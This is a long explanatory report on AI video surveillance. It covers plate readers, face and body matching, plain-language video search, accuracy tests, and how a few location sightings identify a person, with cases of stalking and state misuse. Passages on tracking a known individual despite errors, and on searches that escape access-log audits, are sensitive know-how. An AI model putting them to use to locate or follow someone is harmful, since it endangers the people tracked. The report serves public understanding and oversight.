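# AI video surveillance: how operators and governments can misuse it against individuals, and what limits them

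## What these systems are and who operates them

AI video surveillance uses software to recognise what cameras record, mostly vehicles and people, and to file it for later searches. A police chief in a small Georgia town used one such system to follow his former girlfriend. He looked up her license plate and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times, according to *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, an August 2026 Washington Post investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer. As chief, he could authorise his own access, because the vendor's rules let the head of a police agency decide who gets a login.

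### From the camera to the search screen

Nearly all of these systems work the same way. A camera takes a picture, and software turns the picture into labels, such as a plate number or a match to a stored face. A database stores the labels with the time and place, and an operator searches them from a screen. An operator can be anyone with access, such as a police officer, a dispatcher, a security guard, a company employee, or an intelligence analyst.

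The police forces that run Britain's national automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) system have published an assessment of its privacy risks, *National ANPR Service* (2025). Its cameras, which Americans call license plate readers, read the registration of each passing vehicle, and the system immediately checks it against a watchlist of wanted vehicles, known in the United States as a hot list. A match alerts officers, who may stop the car. The system also stores a record of every vehicle, wanted or not, with a close-up of the plate, a wider picture of the front or rear, the time and the location. The retention period for these records is one year, though most staff with access may search only the latest 90 days. Users must enter a reason for each search, which is saved in an access log showing who searched for what and when. A supervisor can later audit the log for improper searches.

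Alerts flag only vehicles that someone has already put on a list, but stored records let operators trace drivers nobody previously suspected. An operator who becomes curious about a driver in June can look up where that driver went in May. In Flock Safety's system, the largest in the United States and the one the Georgia chief used, officers can search without a warrant, either by plate number or by a vehicle's appearance, such as any white minivan with bumper stickers.

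### The kinds of camera

Closed-circuit television (CCTV) cameras film streets, squares and stations. For most of CCTV's history, a person had to watch the screens or go back through the recordings. Software can now do this work using existing cameras. Hong Kong launched a police CCTV network called SmartView in 2024 and has since installed more than 5,000 cameras, according to Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026). On November 16, 2026, the police switched on face recognition across the network, using software that compares a face in an image with stored faces. The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026) gives the target as 60,000 cameras by 2028. Cameras that people accepted in 2024 as ordinary CCTV may now recognize faces.

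License plate readers are mounted on roadside poles or patrol cars. Flock leases its cameras for around $3,000 each per year. They use solar power and connect over cellular networks, so a town can put them almost anywhere. Axon, Motorola and Leonardo sell rival systems.

Body cameras and drones add footage from wherever officers are. Companies now sell software that searches body-camera footage, and Kiowa County Press' *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* describes how police would likely combine these tools at a protest, with a drone filming the crowd, traffic cameras and plate readers recording the people and cars nearby, and software searching hours of footage in minutes. Drones are Flock's fastest-growing product line, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026).

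Homes and businesses own many cameras too. Homeowners associations, apartment complexes and strip malls lease Flock cameras and can search their own local feeds. In New Orleans, residents and businesses put up 200 cameras with live face recognition on private property and fed the video to a nonprofit, Project NOLA. Officers who had installed its app received an alert with the location whenever a camera matched someone to a wanted list. In 2022, the city council had limited police use of face recognition to specific violent crimes and required trained examiners to check the results. But the council had assumed that the police would do the searching, as The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* points out. Shortly before the Washington Post reported on the alerts in 2025, the department said it would suspend its use of them.

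Live face recognition can be very fast. In 2020 a Chinese police newspaper reported that a system in Hangzhou identified a man on the street as a fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cites the case but warns that Chinese officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do.

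### How large the systems are

In August 2026 Flock had more than 120,000 cameras in more than 6,000 communities. They recorded 20 billion plate scans a month, and the system had 140,000 active users. Police agencies in 49 states can share and search the data across jurisdictions (Rankin and Lauer, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, Associated Press, 2026). Each agency chooses what to share, so an individual officer may not see all of it. *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (Atlanta Community Press Collective, 2026) reports that the nationwide search covers over 80,000 cameras, including ordinary video cameras as well as plate readers.

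Britain's 12,076 fixed camera sets and 1,878 mobile cameras send in over 100 million plate reads a day. That is three or four times the 25 to 35 million a day given in the government blog post *Police use of automatic number plate recognition* (2016). Flock's monthly total works out at about 650 million scans a day, more than six times the British figure, although the police assessment describes the British network as possibly the largest vehicle surveillance system of its type in the world. Per person, the two are fairly close, at about two scans a day in the United States and one and a half in Britain.

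There is no comprehensive official count of China's surveillance cameras. Outside estimates run to the hundreds of millions, and one report puts a single national programme, Skynet, at 600 million, while a Communist Party magazine claimed 20 million in 2017. These figures differ too widely to support more than the rough conclusion that the network is the world's largest by a wide margin. Local numbers are a little more reliable. In 2021, the control centre of Pudong, a district of Shanghai, was connected to at least 290,000 cameras, more than twice as many as Flock now has across the United States. The Star's *From beaches to ski slopes, photos show how cameras keep watch* (2025) reports that some of China's cameras also read number plates, letting police follow a vehicle in real time.

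Growth has slowed in at least one country, the United States. DeFlock, a group that campaigns against Flock's cameras, counted more than 50 American agencies or jurisdictions that cancelled, suspended or rejected Flock contracts, or switched their cameras off, between January and mid-August 2026. In December the company cut 391 of its 1,409 jobs after a year in which sales grew more slowly than it had expected.

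### What the cameras help to solve

Police want these systems to investigate crimes and find missing people. American departments credit plate readers with locating missing people and tracking suspects in violent crimes, including the suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University. British forces say they use them against car theft, uninsured driving, organised crime and terrorism. Officers also value speed, because a plate lead is often most useful in the first hour. Flock says it helped with more than a million criminal investigations in 2025.

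That number measures use rather than effect, because a search in a case file counts as help even if detectives would have solved the case without it. Flock went further in a 2024 study, claiming that its cameras were instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime in the United States. One of the two academics named on the study, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later told reporters that he "would have done things much differently". He had found the information police departments collect too varied and incomplete for meaningful work, according to 404 Media's *Researcher who oversaw Flock surveillance study now has concerns about it*.

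The independent evidence includes two randomised experiments, both more than a decade old, on plate readers mounted in patrol cars. Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University sent camera-equipped patrols to places with a lot of car theft and detected no effect on theft. *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012) found that the readers led to more recovered cars and more arrests but did not reduce theft. *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) examined how investigators in one large city used a large network of fixed cameras. The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* cites that study as evidence that, under certain conditions, readers may improve clearance rates (the share of reported crimes that police close, usually by an arrest) for car theft and robbery.

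The best estimate for modern fixed cameras comes from a 2026 working paper by the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both former police officers, who described their results in City Journal. They used monthly FBI crime data to track car theft at 216 agencies around the month each switched on its first Flock camera. To separate the cameras' effect from wider trends, they compared these agencies with about 1,800 others of similar size. In the first year, theft fell about 11 percent relative to the comparison group, and arrests for it rose about 16 percent. The cameras did not detectably speed up the return of stolen cars overall, though among the cars that police or owners did recover, the typical one turned up about six hours sooner. Flock supplied the installation dates but, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026), neither paid for the research nor shaped it.

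The result deserves some weight, but it has a weakness that Mourtgos and Adams partly acknowledge. Arrests began to rise some months before the cameras went live, probably because departments tend to buy cameras as part of a broader push against car theft, and that push could explain some of the fall in theft. Mourtgos and Adams note that other property crime in those places did not drop as much. This is evidence against a general decline in crime, but much weaker evidence against a campaign aimed at car thieves, which would not reduce burglary either. American police cleared 8.2 percent of vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023, so a 16 percent increase in arrests would raise the rate to about 9.5 percent, and more than nine in ten thefts would still end without an arrest.

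Critics of these systems also cite some weak evidence. The Atlanta Community Press Collective found that a network of more than 28,000 linked cameras had not improved the city's clearance rates. The rate for car theft was 9.9 percent in 2021, 3.9 percent in 2024 and 10.2 percent in 2025, according to Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes*. But the years with low rates coincided with a wave of thefts that exploited a flaw in Kia cars, and figures from one city, with no comparison group, cannot show what would have happened without the cameras. The lack of a comparison also weakens the claim by Project NOLA's supporters that it contributed to a marked drop in crime in New Orleans.

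According to Mourtgos and Adams's summary of the research, ordinary CCTV reduces property crime in the places it covers and helps solve cases when someone retrieves the footage. The strongest studies come from Medellín, Stockholm, Montevideo and China, so it is unclear how far their findings apply to an American suburb.

### Three kinds of abuse

The ways an operator or a government can turn these systems against a person differ in whose rule, if anyone's, the search breaks.

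Insider abuse occurs when an operator uses authorised access for a purpose the organisation does not permit, as the Georgia chief did. Police departments agree in their contracts to use Flock only for genuine criminal investigations. Authorities in the United States have charged at least 50 officers with misusing plate readers, or accused them of it. The organisation and the victim both want such abuse stopped, at least on paper, so a log and an honest auditor can help. In 2026 a department in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after Flock's audit software flagged their searches.

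Repurposing happens when an organisation collects data for one reason and then uses it, or lets others use it, for a reason that residents never agreed to. For example, a council approves plate readers to catch car thieves, and its residents later learn that agencies have been searching such cameras for immigration enforcement. Reporters found in May 2025 that this had happened repeatedly through Flock's nationwide search. The officer running the search may be following a supervisor's instructions, so an audit that looks for personal misuse, such as an officer tracking a partner, will miss it. Limits on which outside agencies may search, and for which offences, do more to prevent repurposing. Flock announced an option of this kind in August 2026.

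Some governments write rules that permit harm to individuals. During the 2022 protests against China's Covid lockdowns, police traced protesters who had covered their faces and had never dealt with an officer, visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. Ryan and colleagues report no sign that any officer exceeded his orders.

Even excellent access logs would not prevent abuses that such a police force's own rules allow. A log would show an authorised officer, a time, a case number and a reason, such as an unlawful gathering, and an auditor would find that the search followed the rules. Someone would have to challenge the rules themselves, but in China the Communist Party controls the police, the prosecutors and the courts. Ryan and colleagues call meaningful human oversight of AI in that justice system "structurally impossible". Checks on officials can even discourage them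 from dropping a case. In Shanghai, when case-handling software recommends prosecution and a prosecutor would rather not prosecute, the prosecutor has to explain why and send an approval form up the hierarchy.

Deleting records sooner helps against all three kinds of abuse because no operator can search deleted records, but it relies on the people who run the database to delete them. Hong Kong's police say they will keep SmartView data for no more than six months and that officers will review whatever the software flags. They also told a Chinese state newspaper that the network's purposes include national security as well as fighting crime and finding lost children (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*). How much a resident has to fear from the cameras depends largely on what the authorities count as a threat to national security,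 and auditing individual searches would not change that definition.

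## How AI turns video into searchable records of people

A city with 1,000 cameras records 24,000 hours of video a day, which would take 3,000 eight-hour shifts to watch. No police force has the staff for that, so operators search records that software makes from the video.

License plate records are plain text, so finding a plate is no harder than finding a word in a document. Because people carry no such label, a system that searches for a person needs a way to measure how similar two pictures are.

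### Detecting, following and describing

The first step is detection, in which a neural network, a program that learns from examples, draws a box around each person, car or bag in a frame of video. Fast detectors find only the categories in their training data. Slower "open-vocabulary" detectors accept a written description, so an operator can search for something unusual, such as a man carrying a ladder, without training the software to find it.

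The software then links each person's boxes from one frame to the next. At 25 frames a second, nobody moves far between frames, so a tracking program predicts where each box should appear and matches it to the new box that fits best. The matched boxes form a track, which is one person's path past one camera. Tracks often break. If someone walks behind a bus, for example, the software may start a new track when they come out on the other side.

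Face recognition software can still identify a person when it breaks their movement through a video into several tracks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of face recognition, and *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) explains how NIST scores software on video. If the software splits one woman's walk into three tracks, it runs three searches, and NIST counts a success if any of them finds her. A camera that films someone for ten seconds takes about 250 pictures, and one good picture can be enough to identify them.

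Another neural network computes an embedding, usually a list of several hundred numbers, from the clearest pictures in a track. Developers train this network on many pictures of many people so that it gives similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. After enough training, it also works on people it was not trained on, which makes it useful for surveillance. The closeness of two lists indicates whether they come from the same person, but no single number in a list stands for a feature a person could name, such as a long nose.

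### Comparing and ranking

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b, each with n numbers, it is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The result runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Take embeddings of only two numbers. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the top line is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) the top line is −12 + 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0.

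A search computes this score between the operator's starting picture and every embedding in the stored set, called the gallery, then sorts the results. The search takes little computation because the system computes each stored embedding only once, when the video comes in. NIST's video test allowed software one second, on a single core of an ordinary processor, to search a gallery of 10,000 people.

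In what NIST calls "investigation", the system applies no score threshold, so the operator always gets a ranked list of candidates, even if the person is not in the gallery, and has to reject the wrong ones by eye. In what NIST calls "identification", the system raises an alert only when a score reaches a threshold. Live watchlists use identification because nobody could review a list of candidates for every passer-by. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but causes the system to miss more people, and no setting eliminates both kinds of error.

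The two modes can perform very differently. For at least 5 percent of images in the face recognition tests that NIST (2019) reported, the right person ranked first but with a score so weak that a stranger could also have reached it. An automatic alert would have missed these matches, but a human reviewer might well have found them.

### Faces, bodies and vehicles

The same steps serve three kinds of search, which differ in what the embedding describes and so in how long a match stays useful.

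Face recognition compares images of faces, which change slowly. NIST tests the software on pairs of photographs taken more than 12 years apart. Governments also hold large collections of named faces from passports, driving licences and arrests, so a match can reveal an unknown passer-by's name. But the camera needs a reasonable view of the face. The usual obstacles, according to Hom and colleagues, are a turned head, distance, an old camera, motion blur and heavy video compression.

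Re-identification links sightings of the same person by comparing whole bodies, using clothing, build or gait. It works from behind and at resolutions too low for face recognition. It does not produce a name, and a match based on clothing fails once the person changes clothes. But if cameras follow an unnamed person across a city centre and one of them gets a clear view of their face, or films them getting into a car, a name obtained from that footage can be linked to the whole route.

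Vehicle recognition compares make, colour and distinguishing features such as stickers or a roof rack. Factories make thousands of identical cars, so appearance mostly narrows the search. A plate read by any camera along the way identifies the car and leads to its registered owner.

### Searching video in plain language

Older systems could search only for what their designers had planned, such as a number plate, a vehicle colour or a face from a photograph. An operator needed a sample image to find a person by appearance, as Nasha Niva notes in a summary of Financial Times reporting on China. Newer software from Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, lets operators search with a phrase such as "woman in a red hat".

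Operators can search video using written descriptions because developers can train one network on images and another on text to produce embeddings, or lists of numbers, in the same space. Training on large sets of captioned pictures moves each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. The system can then convert "woman in a red hat" into an embedding and use cosine similarity to compare it with the embedding of every person the cameras have recorded. Operators can therefore search old video for features that nobody chose to label in advance.

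Searching a shared embedding space works well for finding things that look like a description, but less well for answering questions about what happened. For those questions, a system can pass the best matches to a vision-language model, which answers text questions about images or video. The embedding search narrows a day of video to a few dozen clips, and the slower model checks each one, for example to determine whether one man handed another a bag or only stood beside him.

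The fullest public account of this kind of search in use is a Financial Times article from June 2026, which The Irish Times reprinted as *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026). According to the article, older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while the new ones let intelligence officers look for two men handing over a bag, a person who has changed clothes several times in a day, or a vehicle that has passed the same spot repeatedly. A European official whose country uses the technology in its cities said, "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects". Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, quoted the article at length in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026) and singled out people's new ability to ask an AI questions about footage and get answers. He had argued some years earlier that AI would make mass spying possible, as computers and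 networks had made mass surveillance possible.

These examples differ in difficulty. The handover happens in one clip. To find a person who keeps changing clothes, the system must recognise the person across several cameras by something other than clothes, and detect that the clothes differ. To find the circling vehicle, it must link sightings of the same vehicle and count them. Searches for behaviour over a day therefore depend on re-identification, and its mistakes affect their results.

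The article is based on interviews with nearly a dozen people, including intelligence officers and security officials in four countries, and it quotes two companies that sell such tools. A co-founder of one, Airis, said that AI had shortened this sort of work "from days to minutes" within the past year. The article gives no figure for how often a search returns the right clip. Its main case is Israel's use of Iranian traffic cameras before the killing of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei in February 2026. Israel also had human sources and other intelligence, so outsiders cannot tell how much the video search contributed.

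The article also describes a failure in the search for the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar. Israel and its allies spent vast resources on the search, including gait analysis to pick his long stride out of crowds. Soldiers killed him in October 2024 in what the military called a chance encounter. A drone had filmed him in his last moments, but he was not recognised because he was wearing goggles and a tightly wound scarf.

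*Refer-CityFlow and M3Track* (Nguyen, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows vehicles across roadside cameras from a typed request such as "the black SUV from camera 6, reappearing in cameras 7 and 9". A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, first turns the request into fields for colour, vehicle type, cameras and time. If something is missing, such as which part of town the cameras are in, the software prompts the user for it. It then selects the recorded or live video, runs a detector and a tracker on each camera, and joins the tracks between cameras. The user needs no training in any of these steps. *OmniPT* (2025) applies large vision-language models to tracking pedestrians. Its tasks include following everyone in a scene who fits a description, from one or several viewpoints.

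### How accurate the matching is

The accuracy of face recognition depends heavily on the picture, and on good still photographs it makes very few mistakes. NEC (2026), a Japanese company, had an error rate of 0.06 percent in NIST's test with still images of 12 million people, in results dated 13 February 2026. In March 2023 the best rate on the corresponding mugshot test was 0.12 percent, according to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's summary of NIST's figures. By August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French company, had taken first place in all the mugshot tests, though its announcement gives no error rate. Companies announce the categories they win, but NIST runs the tests itself on images that developers do not see.

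Street cameras rarely get a mugshot. For surveillance, NIST's video test is more relevant, since it uses footage of people who are walking past and not posing. NIST ran it in 2015 and again in 2024, when 11 companies submitted 31 algorithms. Hom and colleagues compare the best results on the same footage:

| Setting | People in the gallery | Missed by the best 2015 software | Missed by the best 2024 software |
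|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Television footage | 935 | 62% | 20% |

NIST measured these miss rates with different limits on false matches. In the concourse, it set the threshold so that the software made ten false matches over about 48 hours of video. In the arena, it allowed 200 over 133 hours. Some of the sets are also small, and the concourse filming used 50 actors. Even so, the improvement is too large and consistent to be an accident of the test. The television footage stayed hard because celebrities often appear in profile and the stored pictures of them were no better than the footage.

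Distance still limits face recognition. With a long lens and people who cooperated, software could recognise faces at 300 metres through heavily distorted air, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond. The results cover 11 companies but leave out some important suppliers, including Hikvision and Huawei. Chinese local authorities are adding software from both to old cameras, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*.

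NIST left body, gait and clothing out of the 2024 video test, so the evidence on re-identification comes mainly from small academic datasets. Market-1501, a standard one, has 32,668 images of 1,501 people from 6 cameras. MSMT17 has 126,441 images of 4,101 people from 15 cameras (*Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Image- and Text-Based Person Re-Identification*, 2025). More people than that pass through a large station in an hour. Larger galleries include more people in similar clothes, such as a black coat and jeans, so scores on these datasets are probably close to the best a city system could achieve.

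The same caution applies to finding people from a written description. Researchers report Rank-1, the share of searches in which the first result shows the right person, and Rank-10, the share in which at least one of the first ten does. The usual dataset is CUHK-PEDES, whose standard test has 3,074 images of 1,000 people. A 2021 method reached a Rank-1 of 61.37 percent on it, according to the comparison in *GEA* (2025). By April 2026, *Harnessing Weak Pair Uncertainty for Text-based Person Search* (2026) reported a Rank-1 of 77.88 percent and a Rank-10 of 94.57 percent. *ROGLE* (June 2026) reached a Rank-1 of 76.93 percent on CUHK-PEDES, but 66.97 percent on ICFG-PEDES and 65.20 percent on RSTPReid, which its makers designed to resemble real surveillance.

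In these tests, an annotator wrote the description while looking at the picture. A witness who saw someone for two seconds would write a worse description, which would make the search less accurate. But an operator who has just seen the person on another camera, or at home that morning, can describe them about as well as the annotators could. One dataset described in *LightAIR* (2026) has more detailed descriptions, averaging 80.8 words, and *Cross-modal Fuzzy Alignment Network for Text-Aerial Person Retrieval and A Large-scale Benchmark* (2026) extends search by description to aerial images.

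Following a described target from camera to camera is much less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues tested this for vehicles only, using 1,699 requests collected from 50 people and a group of four cameras. Their system scored 44.10 on HOTA, a scale from 0 to 100 that combines finding the right vehicles with keeping their identities consistent from frame to frame. Systems built to follow a description within one camera scored between 14.95 and 18.28. A method designed for several cameras that film the same scene scored about 0.05 when the researchers applied it to this network without retraining. The main scores are generous because they do not penalise software that finds the right car on two cameras but labels it as two different cars.

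Software can currently rank possible matches well, but it cannot reliably follow someone across a city on its own. An operator who checks each match by eye can correct many of its errors.

### Why most alerts for a rare target are false

Even software with a low error rate can raise mostly false alerts if few of the people it scans are wanted. Suppose that 50,000 people walk past a camera in a day, and that the software raises a false alert for one in every 10,000 and catches eight in ten wanted people. It raises five false alerts that day. If ten wanted people walk past, it also raises eight correct alerts, so 8 of the 13 are right. If only one wanted person walks past, the same software raises 0.8 correct alerts on average, and only about one alert in seven is right.

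The Metropolitan Police has recently reported a false alert rate lower than one in 10,000. It counted 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year in London, or about one in 250,000 (*Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*). At that rate, the same 50,000 people would produce about one false alert every five days. The force credits live facial recognition with 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025 (*Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025), so false alerts were a small fraction of all alerts.

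The British Transport Police had a similarly low false alert rate when they scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations. They got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology and was quoting a newspaper. If the figures are right, either nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras or the software missed them. We can't tell which from the false alert rate, because it doesn't count misses.

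False alerts can also affect some groups more than others. NIST explains on its page *FRTE Demographics* that some algorithms give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from certain groups, for instance because the training data contained too few of their faces. A single threshold then produces more false matches in those groups, even with perfect photographs. The effect grows when people from the same group are both on the watchlist and in the crowd.

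In the London force's annual report, eight of ten false alerts involved black people. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes the force as saying that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The significance depends on what share of passers-by were black. If half were, eight or more out of ten would come up by chance about 5 percent of the time. If 30 percent were, it would happen less than 0.2 percent of the time. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of a bias, but they suggest there is one unless about half the passers-by were black.

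Poorly run systems do much worse. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years after finding that its system had produced thousands of false matches.

### Why errors do not protect someone the operator knows

An officer who watches a crowd for wanted strangers needs software that is right nearly every time, because each false alert may lead police to stop an innocent person. An officer looking for a former girlfriend can use much less accurate software, because he knows her face and her coat and can dismiss the wrong matches himself. At five seconds a picture, he can check 50 candidates in about four minutes.

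NIST's two test modes show how much this helps. In the March 2023 results, Neurotechnology's own algorithm missed 24.12 percent of people photographed at immigration kiosks, many of them looking down at a touchscreen, when the score had to clear a threshold. It missed 5.10 percent when the right person only had to rank first. For faces in profile, it missed 16.00 and 5.81 percent. The gap was narrower for the best algorithms, and results have improved since. So the systems least fit for automatic alerts can still help someone who checks the matches himself, which makes a mediocre system more dangerous to the person he is looking for than its published error rates suggest.

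An operator tracking a woman gets more than one chance to find her. If the software fails to recognize her on half of the cameras she passes, and the failures are independent, five cameras on her way home will all miss her only about 3 percent of the time. The failures would not be fully independent, since a hood or an umbrella hides her from every camera on the route, but she makes the journey again the next day. A few sightings can reveal her home address and routine.

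Sinwar's case shows how far someone may have to go to avoid being found. He covered his face and had an armed organisation to hide him, options that someone who takes the same bus to work every morning doesn't have.

The remaining mistakes tend to affect people other than the one being sought. An operator who mistakes one woman for another in a similar coat may follow or confront a stranger. *ReWorld-Track* (2026), which presents a system for following people and vehicles across cameras from a description, warns in its ethics statement that a wrong match could affect an individual. It calls for authorisation, access controls and limits on how long operators keep the data.

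Plain-language search may also make abuse harder to detect afterwards. When a police chief looks up one plate hundreds of times, an auditor can find the pattern by counting the plate's entries in the access log. But someone tracking a woman with plain-language search might look for a green coat near the station one day and a blue coat the next. To find out that both searches were for the same woman, an auditor would need to see the images they returned, which a log of search terms alone does not contain.

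## How separate sightings reveal a private life

A photograph of a car on a public road shows only what any passer-by could have seen. Few drivers mind, because passers-by forget, but a database keeps the sightings. An operator who sorts them by plate can work out habits that no single picture shows. Police and intelligence officers call this pattern-of-life analysis, and they use it to predict where a person will be or to notice when their routine changes.

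### What repetition shows

People repeat their movements. According to *Urban Mobility* (2022), the chance that someone returns to a place peaks 24, 48 and 72 hours after a visit, and trips between home and work dominate most people's travel. A simple rule can find those two places. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi, 2025) used 75 days of phone locations from 100,000 people in Japan. It assumed that each person lived in the map square where their phone appeared most often between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and worked in the square where it appeared most often between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. About 68 percent of people had a home and work pair that nobody else in the data shared. The rule gets night-shift workers wrong, but an operator studying one person would probably notice.

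Overlapping location records can reveal relationships. The Institute for Justice's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) describes Convoy Analysis, a feature sold by Flock that finds cars its cameras have repeatedly seen at the same places at about the same times. The institute is a law firm representing two drivers who sued the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras. Police use the feature to find a suspect's accomplices, but it would work as well for finding out whose car is repeatedly seen near an ex-wife's. The feature can also mislead. *Urban Mobility* summarises research on bus passengers in Singapore, which found that commuters travel with the same "familiar strangers" day after day. Two neighbours who have never spoken could look like a convoy because they leave for work at the same time.

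An operator who knows where a car or phone has been can look up what is there and infer a person's health, religion or politics. Mishra and colleagues marked the map squares containing places such as hospitals, places of worship, addiction services and political organisations. Among people who visited any of these squares, the one they visited most identified almost nobody, but their top three together singled out more than half. One visit is weak evidence because a square also contains shops and flats. A car that passes the same mosque every Friday at noon is much better evidence of the driver's religion.

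### How few points single out a person

Removing names from location records does little to hide whose they are. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour and the antenna that handled the connection. Four of these records, picked at random for each person, were enough to uniquely identify 95 percent of people.

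To test whether a few points can single someone out, researchers draw them from that person's record and count how many records in the whole dataset contain all of them. If only one does, the person is unique. Each extra point sharply reduces the number of matches. If one person in 1,000 is near a given antenna in a given hour, about one in a million will match two unrelated points. Real points are related, because people who live near each other also tend to shop near each other, so the number of matches falls more slowly.

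Critics objected that people look unique only because the datasets are small. One of them, El Emam, estimated that four points would identify just 1 percent of people in a dataset of about 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the objection on phone records from a million people. Three points identified 98 percent of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93 percent in the full million. From a sample of 200,000 people in the same data, El Emam's method predicted that two points would identify 30 percent of the million, but the measured share was about 70 percent. Their own model extrapolates that four points would identify 93 percent of 60 million people, though the lower bound they could prove is only 22 percent, or 87 percent with five points.

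Removing real locations and dates from movement records does not protect people much either. The Japanese data had neither, but Mishra and colleagues identified the city as Nagoya by comparing how crowded the grid squares were with public population figures. They then worked out the dates from the pattern of public holidays, including a one-off Tuesday holiday for the emperor's enthronement, and confirmed them with a day when a typhoon kept people at home. Once the locations and dates were restored, two points singled out about 97 percent of people.

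A few sightings by plate readers can also single out a vehicle. In *Quantifying privacy vulnerability of individual mobility traces* (2019), Gao, Sun and Cai used a month of records from 516 detectors in Guangzhou, China, which had logged 14 million vehicles. Five sightings singled out about 90 percent of vehicles in a random sample of 100,000, even when the researchers blurred each time to the nearest half-day. They also found that the number of vehicles matching a single sighting grows in proportion to the size of the database. Five blurred sightings would therefore single out fewer than 90 percent of the full 14 million.

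An operator with a working login can already see the plates, and the uniqueness of people's movements can help match one to a stranger. Norfolk's system can list every photograph that one camera took in a given period. An operator who saw a woman at a gym on Tuesday evening and at a café on Saturday morning could pull the lists from the camera nearest each place for those times and look for a car that appears on both.

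Totals are much safer to share than individual records. Van de Vyvere and Colpaert (2022), in *Using ANPR data to create an anonymized linked open dataset*, turned records from 43 plate readers in Kortrijk, Belgium, into hourly and daily counts and dropped any count below ten vehicles. Planners could still see the traffic from these counts, which did not include any vehicle's route.

### How phones differ from cameras

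Most of this research uses phones, which leave far denser records than cameras do. In *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 Supreme Court case on phone location records, police had obtained 12,898 location points for one man, an average of 101 a day. People keep their phones with them at home overnight, so phone records show directly where they live. A plate reader records a parked car only if the car is in front of it, so an operator has to infer the home from the last camera a car passes in the evening and the first it passes in the morning. This gives only a neighbourhood, not an address.

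Density affects how identifiable people are, even among phone users. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points identified nearly 75 percent of people in Shenzhen, China, and that more points raised the share only to about 80 percent. Phone users there were harder to identify than Americans, possibly because many of them made few calls.

Cameras are more precise than phone antennas. An antenna covers an area, often around a square kilometre, whereas a camera places a car on one stretch of road at one second and keeps a photograph of it.

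### What Norfolk's cameras recorded

The lawsuit in Norfolk made public an unusually detailed account of what such a network collects about ordinary drivers. The police there have 176 Flock cameras in 75 clusters, with up to four cameras at busy intersections. The *Opinion and Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia says that in four and a half months of early 2025, the cameras photographed the cars of the two plaintiffs, Lee Schmidt about 475 times and Crystal Arrington about 325 times. An earlier report, Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025), citing NBC News, gives a total of 526 for Schmidt over the 134 days from February 19 to July 2.

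The court's totals work out to about 3.5 sightings a day for Schmidt and 2.4 for Arrington. The plaintiffs say these totals are too low because they include only complete plate reads, and the city says they are too high because a camera sometimes photographs the same car twice within seconds. The police had never searched for either car except for the lawsuit.

Both drivers were among the 5 percent of vehicles with the most plate matches. The average car that Norfolk's cameras detect appears once every two days, according to the City of Norfolk's *Defendants' Memorandum in Support of Their Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). That average probably includes many visitors, so a resident who drives to work would usually appear more often. At these rates, an operator searching for one plate would find roughly this many sightings:

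| Car | 30 days | 21 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt's | 106 | 74 | 25 |
| Arrington's | 73 | 51 | 17 |
| Average detected car | 15 | 10 or 11 | 3 or 4 |

Norfolk kept records for 30 days until a state law cut the period to 21 in July 2025.

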